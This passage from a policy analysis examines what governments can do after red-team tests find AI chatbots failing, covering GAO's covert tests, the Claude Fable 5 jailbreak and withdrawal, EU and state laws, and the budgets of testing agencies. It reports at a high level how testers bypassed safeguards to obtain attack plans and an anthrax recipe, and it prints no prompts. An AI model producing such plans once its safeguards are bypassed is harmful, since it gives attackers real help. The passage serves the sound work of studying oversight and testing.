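No one seems to have rerun the ten-chatbot test. In October 2026 the center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, was still citing the original result to the New York City Council, according to Newsroom America's *Center for Countering Digital Hate Tells New York City Council* (2026). By then the figures may have been out of date, since some companies' chatbots could have improved or become worse. The researchers wondered whether Claude would do as well again after Anthropic weakened its safety commitments, although the promise to pause concerned the development of dangerous models, not how Claude answers teenagers.

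Other groups have since run related tests. *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reported that questions from Tech Against Terrorism still drew seriously dangerous answers in October. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes the Christchurch Call Foundation's test of 11 chatbots for their potential to radicalise users. These tests show that the general problem persists, but they did not repeat the earlier test, so they can't show whether Meta's fix worked.

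On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings and filters for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, had tested ChatGPT in the weeks before the launch, and afterward it ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which covers more than 4,000 prompts, reports that ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but that it failed to direct users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it and that some protections had become worse.

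OpenAI had also promised to notify parents about dangerous chats. The testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. The institute takes money from AI companies, including some whose products it reviews, but says it has full control over its results.

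The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT in 2025 and again in 2026. In the first test, its researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers and classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, PBS reported. OpenAI introduced parental controls that September and the teen version a year later. Publicity may have helped, but the order of events doesn't establish that the test caused either change. In November 2026 the group reported that 41% of responses to simulated children were harmful, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which calls it the Center for Countering Digital Harm. The share rose to 82% when the researchers used simple methods of getting around the safeguards. The fall from over half to 41% is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT had improved, unless the two tests used the same prompts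 and the same standard of harm.

In November 2026 the state of Oregon sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. The center says its 2025 research is helping Oregon's case. If the state wins, a court may be able to order changes that the researchers and journalists could only request.

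## What governments can compel after a failed test

Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI could take years, and it concerns harm that has allegedly already happened. A government agency that tests AI systems could act sooner. Its options after a bad result depend on its legal powers, and an agency may have some powers but not others.

Suppose an agency finds that a chatbot gives usable instructions for making a poison in 3 of 100 attempts:

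| Power | What the agency could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request access | Ask to test the next version before release | The company can refuse |
| Demand information | Find out whether the company already knew | The chatbot stays the same |
| Test | Measure how often the chatbot fails | The company can dispute or ignore the result |
| Publish | Warn the public and embarrass the company | Too much detail could help a poisoner |
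| Require a repair | Set a failure rate that the chatbot must meet | Nobody may know how to meet it |
| Block or withdraw | Keep the chatbot off the market until it passes | Harmless users lose it too |
| Fine | Make it expensive to ignore the problem | A rich company may prefer to pay |

An agency that can test a chatbot and publish the results, but can't order a repair or a withdrawal, has no authority over the chatbot, however good the evidence is.

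### Four chatbots and a congressional auditor

GAO, which had audited the TSA's covert tests of airport screeners, covertly tested AI itself in 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, had asked it to describe how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the four most used platforms that April: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to damage the economy. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

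Each platform produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. Safeguards reacted in all four tests by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, but GAO got past them with common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. It noted that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. GAO withheld the prompts and the dangerous details, and did not reveal which platform produced each plan.

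GAO tested each platform only once, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports. One successful attempt proves that a platform's safeguards can fail. All four platforms failed, which also suggests that a persistent investigator will usually succeed. If each had an even chance of holding out, all four would have failed only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). But one test of one scenario per platform is too little to rank them. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models.

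The companies also pointed to how often their safeguards had worked. GAO had sent one platform more than 300 prompts, and the company's representatives counted about a third of the replies as harmless, a third as refusals and a third as attempts to steer the user towards something less dangerous. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, gave the company some credit for this but added that his investigators had still obtained what they wanted. If only three of 300 replies had been dangerous, the attack success rate would have been 1%, but those three might still have been enough for a plan.

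All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. GAO shared its findings with the companies that asked, so some of the improvements may have fixed problems it found, but nobody outside the companies can tell without a second round of tests. GAO dated its report October 16 and released it on November 18, about seven months after the tests. By then the companies had released new models.

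The report ends with concluding observations and the companies' replies, and makes no recommendations to the companies or any federal agency. Its formal recipient, Hassan, responded that an attack planned with AI was only a matter of time unless Congress acted. FedScoop expects her to lead the Senate's homeland security committee when Democrats take control of Congress, so the finding reached someone with influence over new laws. But a law could take years, and the companies do not have to do anything in the meantime.

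### What a federal agency has to answer

GAO has more ways to follow up when it examines government bodies, as it usually does. In a review of how federal agencies buy AI, for example, GAO made one recommendation each to the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the General Services Administration. Federal law requires the head of an agency to report to Congress on what the agency has done about such recommendations, and GAO keeps a public record of each one. When the White House budget office disagreed with a recommendation about AI because the office had recently taken action, GAO maintained that the recommendation was still warranted.

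The VA Office of Inspector General used the same method on two AI chat tools that hospital staff could use for work involving patient information. Its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* found that the department had not classified either tool as "high-impact", although it had given that label to a more specialised tool for writing clinical notes. The label would have triggered safety requirements such as testing before use. In interviews, leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised individual users' responsibility. Staff also had no AI-specific way to report safety problems caused by AI-written records.

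This was a review of management, not a red-team exercise, but it addressed all three of its recommendations to a specific official, the Under Secretary for Health. It recommended that he or his office define which clinical uses were allowed, consider extending the stricter safeguards to the chat tools, and bring AI into the existing patient safety programmes. The Under Secretary agreed "in principle" with the first recommendation and agreed with the other two. All three remain open in the inspector general's public record.

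An inspector general can't order the VA to switch off a chat tool, and an agency can agree with a recommendation and then take years to carry it out. But anyone can look up who is responsible for carrying it out and whether they have finished. GAO created no such record for the four chatbots. It could have recommended that Congress consider a law, or that an agency such as CAISI repeat the tests after the companies' changes, and then tracked the response.

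### A voluntary framework for the most capable models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI. Under the framework, developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

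The order does not give testers the power to require a repair, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing or approval before release. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for testing, and that Trump rejected it out of concern for innovation. The Brennan Center also asked what would happen if the government and a developer still disagreed after 30 days. Under the order, the developer could apparently release the model anyway, though it might fear the consequences.

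*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out other gaps in the framework. It would miss models whose developers declined to take part, or models outside a narrow definition. Companies that did take part might face more probing questions about their red-teaming results, which gives companies a reason not to participate, especially if their results are bad.

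The order's tests also cover only cyber abilities, so they would probably not include GAO's bombing scenario. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* reports that officials told developers in August that they would not test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't recall such a model after release, so testing it beforehand is arguably more important than testing a model that the developer can still change.

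### How a report by Amazon led to a withdrawal

On June 12, ten days after the order and before its testing process existed, the Commerce Department used export controls, a much stronger power, to bar foreign nationals from two versions of a new model that Anthropic had released on June 9. The ban covered foreign nationals living anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defending computer systems. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

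In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not explain its security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the cause as a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

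This was a real red-team finding, but Anthropic disputed its severity. In the company's tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all of those it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model Anthropic had released the year before. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could get much the same help elsewhere. The government may have had other evidence or expected the method to work on more dangerous requests, but it has not published its reasoning. The comparison with other models comes from Anthropic, which wanted Fable 5 restored.

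In the weeks before the release, US and UK officials, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic had warned at the launch that narrower ones were likely. The Amazon report therefore confirmed a weakness that Anthropic had predicted. The parties had not agreed beforehand on how serious a jailbreak would have to be for the government to act.

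Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but which also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well even of the safeguards in place when the Commerce Department acted.

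On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That standard is much vaguer than a failure rate on a retest, and another developer could not use it to predict whether its own model would pass.

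A finding led to a withdrawal, a repair and a government retest in under three weeks, much faster than the TSA's process for airport weaknesses. Triage was the weakest part, because a narrow bypass that mainly exposed abilities already available from other models led to the same response as a catastrophic one might have. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the people defending computer systems, although the bypass got around Fable's safeguards.

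### GPT-5.6 and the unofficial approval

OpenAI's next release shows how the threat of a withdrawal can influence a company without an order. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and that officials had asked for the limited start. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to limit it to around 20 partners, each approved by the government.

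OpenAI said it had spent several weeks attacking and strengthening the model, and it cited no failed test as the reason for the delay. The government wanted more time for testing, which can be a sensible precaution with a very capable model. But when a delay is a precaution rather than a response to a finding, the developer may have no particular flaw to repair to end it. OpenAI complied but objected to this kind of access process as a long-term arrangement.

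On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as evidence that companies now need permission in practice, whatever the June order says. The centre is a liberal think tank, but others made similar complaints. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme an involuntary system for approving models in advance. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, had described the process to Politico as "opaque, almost vibes-based".

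The legal position is less clear than the political one. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not create a mandatory licensing system without a law authorizing it, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. The Commerce Department avoided that obstacle by using export controls, which let it restrict who may use a model. Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing its model completely. OpenAI received only a request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

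### Who may see the rules

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers criticised an "ad-hoc" strategy. In September, opponents of the secrecy sued federal agencies. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes criticism from Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, and allegations that the framework could conceal manipulation and corruption. These allegations are not evidence that officials have rigged a test.

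In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question also matters for repairs, because UK AISI has found serious flaws in American models before release. A rule that kept new models from UK AISI would remove one of the most experienced groups of testers.

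The government has good reasons to keep some test details secret. A developer that knows the exact test questions can train a model to pass them, and a published jailbreak can help attackers. GAO withheld its prompts for similar reasons. But the government could keep the prompts secret and still publish the definition of a covered model, the time limits, which official makes the decision and how to appeal. After a test, it could also state whether the model failed, whether the developer repaired it and whether testers confirmed the repair.

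Earlier testing agreements had the same weakness. NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The public learned about CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent because OpenAI chose to describe it, and a developer could choose not to disclose a less flattering result.

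### European powers over general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk. Developers of these models must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks, and must report serious incidents. Red teaming is therefore compulsory for the largest models, but the Act does not specify how many attempts to make or what failure rate is acceptable.

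The European Commission, the EU's executive, can act on the results in stages:

1. It can demand documents and information, including the records of adversarial tests.
2. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The developer has to provide access.
3. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can request measures to reduce that risk.
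4. It can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses the Commission's request for a measure can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. Before requesting a measure, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make the developer's promises binding. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

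The developers' duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By the beginning of December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and investigations of this kind can easily take longer.

If the Commission had received Amazon's report, it could legally have demanded Anthropic's own test records and had experts repeat the attack. It might well have learned about the less capable models before deciding on a withdrawal. But those steps take time, and if the bypass had unlocked all of Mythos's abilities, attackers could have used them in the meantime.

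### Laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

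The state can't block a release because a model has failed a test. But a large developer must follow its own published framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If a company has promised in its framework to keep a model off the market until its safeguards pass, releasing the model anyway could be illegal. The company can still rewrite the promise if it publishes the change and a justification. That exception could matter a lot, since Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause.

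New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The final law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

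| | US order of June 2026 | EU AI Act | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Voluntary, by the government | Compulsory, by the developer | No specific duty |
| Government access | If the developer agrees | The Commission can require it | None |
| Repair | No power | The Commission can request it, backed by fines | Only if the developer's own framework requires it |
| Withdrawal | No power, but Commerce used export controls | The Commission can request it, backed by fines | No power |
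| Maximum fine | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

Like the European law, both state laws use the amount of computing to decide which models to cover. The state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The amount of computing is easy to check, but a developer that trains more efficiently could build a dangerous model below the threshold. The US order relies on tests of what a model can do, which is closer to the actual risk, but outsiders cannot see where the NSA has set the threshold.

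### The danger of arbitrary use

Governments can also use a power to withdraw a model for purposes unrelated to safety. The Brennan Center notes that the Defense Department called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February after the company refused to drop contract terms restricting surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. The June withdrawal raised the question of whether the feud had played a part, though allies of the administration denied that it had. The Amazon report provides another explanation, but the secrecy makes it hard to tell how much weight officials gave it.

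The Center for American Progress describes other possible abuses, such as a president approving a model from a company in which his family has invested and blocking a competitor's. A rival could also exploit the system by giving officials a jailbreak that sounds alarming but is minor. A published severity scale would help in both cases, because officials would have to explain why one finding led to a withdrawal and a similar one did not.

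After the withdrawal, Anthropic proposed such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. A low score would suit Anthropic, but the criterion is reasonable, and an independent body could do the scoring.

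Some critics still want governments to keep the power. The Center for American Progress accepts that the withdrawal may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to consider creating a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. A temporary order could let officials act within hours and then require them to present written evidence to a judge within, say, two weeks. Under such a process, the government would have had to explain in the Fable case why the finding mattered if older models could do the same.

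### Whether companies would test less

Binding powers can also discourage the testing they depend on. Suppose a company is considering an extra red-team exercise that costs $1 million. There is a 20% chance its product has a serious flaw. The exercise would find the flaw, and the company could repair it for $5 million. If nobody looks for the flaw, it will eventually cost the company $30 million in lawsuits and lost customers.

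| What the company does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Skips the exercise | $6 million |
| Tests, and repairs any flaw | $2 million |
| Tests, reports any flaw, and loses $50 million from a withdrawal during the repair | $12 million |

Without government involvement, the company saves money by testing, but if it must report what it finds and any serious flaw leads to a withdrawal, it saves money by not testing. If it can keep the result private, it has an incentive to test without telling anyone, so it fixes the flaw but other developers with the same problem never hear about it.

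A government could change this by making the exercise compulsory. A $20 million fine for skipping it would raise the cost of not testing to $26 million, if the company expected to be caught. The government could also let a company keep selling its product while it repairs a moderate flaw it has reported itself, and order withdrawal only for severe flaws or missed deadlines. That would bring the cost of testing and reporting back to about $2 million in most cases.

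Compulsory tests can be weak. A developer could use unimaginative prompts, stop early or hire testers who want to be hired again, and its records would still show that it had done adversarial testing. A regulator can discourage this by occasionally running its own tests and comparing the results, which requires skilled staff and access to the model.

Events after June give some evidence that pressure can increase cooperation. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work with the testers, computing power for their research, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. It also opened a HackerOne programme for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. But these promises came from a company that had just lost its best products for almost three weeks, and they don't show whether other developers now look less hard for flaws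 that officials might hear about.

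## Staff, money, access and time

After the June withdrawal, Anthropic promised the US government computing power, earlier access to new models, and staff to work with government testers. Public testers need all three, and those without enough may have to accept help from the company they are testing.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute. Four experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The test required skill in attacking models, a lot of computing power and access to the chatbot. To act on the result, the institute needed someone who could tell whether the recipe would work, a secure place to keep it, and staff to follow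 up on the fix. If a model is still unreleased, the developer also needs enough time to fix it before release.

### What fails when something is missing

If the attackers lack skill, their failure to break a model may only show that the test was weak. Without biologists or experienced hackers, testers can't tell whether a model's instructions would work or only sound plausible, and the developer can dispute how serious the finding is. An agency without staff to follow up has to take the developer's word that a fix worked. Xander Davies, who leads the British red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back, so his team needs some time for models it has already tested.

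A model can look safer than it is when testers have too little computing. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning, given at a July briefing, that low-budget tests can underestimate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that fails to break into a system when testers can afford only an hour of computing might succeed if a criminal pays for a week.

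Testers also need two versions of the model, one with reduced or removed safeguards and the one that will be released. Developers frequently give CAISI the first kind, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). With these models, testers can measure what a model can do without spending days getting past its refusals. They need the release version because it has the safeguards that customers and attackers will meet. The UK institute gets models early but isn't told how developers trained them, which makes it harder to work out why an attack succeeds.

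Secure facilities let testers use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Without such facilities, testers have to build their tests from public information, which may leave out the methods that worry governments most.

### Three public testers compared

By late October 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The centre remains part of NIST.

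| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | Up to $10 million for 2026, $28 million requested for 2027 | £66 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | No number in NIST's budget presentation | More than 100 technical staff | More than 140, with 71 in the two units for general-purpose models |
| Top of the ordinary pay range | About $195,000 | £145,000 | EU scales for contract staff |
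| Time before release | Up to 30 days under the June order, if the developer agrees | By arrangement with developers | No fixed period |

Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for the American centre in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the money available at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year government loan. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give $11 million as the starting point for the increase to $28 million. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget when they presented those figures in June.

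The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and over £15 million for grants. The New York Times reported £360 million in government backing, which is more than five years of funding at the current rate, so comparing it with one year of American funding exaggerates the gap. The UK's yearly budget is still about eight times the American one.

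Pay explains little of that difference. In May 2026, £145,000 was worth about $195,000, almost exactly the top of the ordinary US government scale. Both governments can pay some senior people more, and both compete with companies that can offer millions of dollars. The British institute can afford more people. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the US government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that cost, $11 million would pay for 31 people, with nothing left for computing.

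The EU has more staff than either, but most don't test models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that just over 40 work in the AI safety unit. That unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027. Pour Demain, a think tank cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If that figure covers the same work as the two units, the office would still be about 50 people short after the 2027 hiring.

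Hiring can also be slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the post of lead scientific adviser was still empty after applications had closed. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser, and can consult a panel of 60 independent experts.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's announcement does not report which models were tested, how many days each took, or how many evaluations led to a repair. An evaluation can also be a standard test of ability, so the total may include little red teaming.

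### What a better-funded centre would do

IFP estimated the cost of the tasks that the Trump administration had given CAISI. It talked to people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its estimates with staffing at bodies such as the UK institute. By its estimate, a limited centre that could run basic tests for the most serious risks would cost $26 million a year, and one that could carry out all the tasks would cost $84 million. The administration's 2027 budget request would therefore pay for roughly the limited centre. IFP wants a bigger centre, but it has published its assumptions, so others can check its calculations.

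The $84 million includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running the evaluations, and $10.2 million for distributing findings and working with industry and other countries. IFP does not mention retesting repairs in any of its headings. The work with industry might include some retesting, but a centre that followed this plan could have eight times its present budget and still employ nobody whose main job was to check what happened to its findings.

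### Whether Washington is weakening its expertise

In October 2026, Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argued that the US government urgently needed to rebuild its expertise. The evidence is strongest on leadership. In April, the US centre for AI safety hired a director and fired him within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November the centre still had no permanent director, other staff had left, and the head of NIST was also running the centre.

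The centre had also stopped publishing its research. In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Budd defended publishing findings openly, partly because CAISI had published security vulnerabilities in Chinese models. If a result stays in a government file, customers can't use it to choose between models, and other developers can't use it to look for the same flaw.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. There is no proof yet that either has happened, but outsiders have little chance of noticing altered findings from a centre that doesn't publish.

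CISA, the cybersecurity agency that is supposed to help design the new testing framework and protect critical infrastructure, has also lost staff. About 1,000 people left in 2025, reducing it to around 2,200, an employee told Cybersecurity Dive. IFP notes that CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after the model's release in April 2026. By contrast, the UK institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

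However, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the administration asked Congress to more than double the centre's budget, and that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. The centre also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. So the charge is right about leadership, public results and staff at CISA, but nobody has cut the centre's small budget. Some of the government's testing work has moved to an agency whose capacity is secret.

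### The National Security Agency's part

Under the June order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, selects the models for early testing. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls putting an intelligence agency in the lead on commercial AI a significant choice. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can decline to give early access but can't opt out of the NSA's oversight.

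Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not name the companies taking part. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that officials had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but that the White House had announced no agreements.

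The NSA has cleared staff, protected computers and long experience of breaking into systems. It can compare a model's attacks with the methods real adversaries use, which a small civilian centre would need years to learn. Its Super Intelligence Security Center works with companies to find and counter vulnerabilities in AI.

But Defense One (2026) reports that the agency also uses AI in its own work. A model that is good at finding unknown flaws is a danger to American networks and a valuable tool for spying on foreign ones. An agency that both protects networks and spies on them may be tempted to keep a useful flaw to itself. There is no public evidence that it has done so with an AI model, but secrecy would make this hard to detect.

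Secrecy can also hinder repairs. A comment in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* notes that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance. If the NSA classifies the details of a successful attack, the engineer who could fix the problem may not be allowed to read them. The agency could write an unclassified version with enough detail to reproduce the failure, but it would need someone with both the technical knowledge and the clearance to write it.

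Testing also covers risks other than cyberattacks. A taskforce called TRAINS, led by CAISI, shares testing expertise among more than ten agencies, including the NSA, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The centre can therefore borrow a biologist or nuclear specialist it could not afford to employ, if the specialist's own agency can spare them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the June order provided no new money for this work, so agencies have to take staff and computing from other work.

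### Scale AI as a private partner

The centre also works with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first result, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level training checked them. Scale tested about 30 advanced models on the questions, and the models generally answered about half of them accurately. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered.

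A model can do well on DualChem by knowing chemistry, so a high score may be a cause for concern. A model's willingness to answer also needs interpretation, because most people who ask such questions are students or chemists. The benchmark mainly helps a red team decide where to attack.

Scale had experience building tests, while the government knew which risks mattered and chose chemistry as the subject. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, said governments need tests that are new to models, because a model can learn to pass a widely distributed one. He offered to repeat the exercise in any other field. Without a partner, a centre with $10 million a year would probably have produced fewer tests.

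The main objection to using Scale is a possible conflict of interest. Scale also works for private customers, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. Someone at Scale could write easier questions in areas where an investor's or customer's model is weak, or favour problems that Scale sells a solution to. FedScoop does not report that this happened with DualChem, and Fenkell said that the government should analyse the results and make the decisions. To do that properly, the centre needs enough chemists of its own to notice a bad question.

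The partnership was also slow. Scale and the centre announced it in February 2025 and published the first benchmark 20 months later. In that time, developers replaced their leading models several times.

### Who pays outside testers

Under a research agreement like Scale's, US law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, services and equipment, but no money, to its partner. Scale therefore has to pay for its own share of the work, and may hope to recover the cost through its reputation or later contracts. Small non-profit groups usually can't afford this.

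The UK institute gives grants to outside researchers, though these cover research in general. IFP's $84 million plan for the US centre would set aside about $7 million for contracts and grants, a tenth of the centre's spending on staff and overheads. Most other money comes from donors or from developers, who pay fees, salaries or bounties. Developers can pay more than governments, but their testers then depend on them for the next contract.

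Companies seldom publish what they pay contract red teamers, and most people who try for a published bounty will not win it. It is therefore hard to tell whether outside testers can afford to do careful work.

### What an exercise costs

The cost of an exercise can be roughly estimated if its length is public. If a government tester costs $350,000 a year and works 1,800 hours, an hour costs about $194. The UK institute took about six hours to break the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Even if four people worked throughout, their 24 hours of work would have cost less than $5,000. The 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's later classifiers would have cost about $330,000 at the same rate. Computing, preparation and reports would add to both figures.

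It therefore takes little work to show that a weak safeguard can fail. Becoming reasonably confident that a strong one will hold takes far more, because testers have to keep going after hundreds of hours without success. An agency that pays per finding, or judges its staff by the number of findings, would discourage this longer testing.

At the same hourly rate, OpenAI's $50,000 bounty for a universal biological jailbreak would cover about 257 hours of work. For an outsider with a one-in-five chance of winning, the expected payout would cover only about 51 hours, so the bounty mainly suits people who already have a promising idea or would do the work for free.

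### A 30-day window

A fixed testing period can leave too little time to repair what testers find. The repair and retest of Claude Fable 5 took 18 days, from June 12 to June 30, 2026. To fit the same work into a 30-day window, government testers would have had to find the bypass by day 12. If they had found it on day 20, the work would have continued until day 38. With the 90 days in the order's earlier draft, they could have found it as late as day 72.

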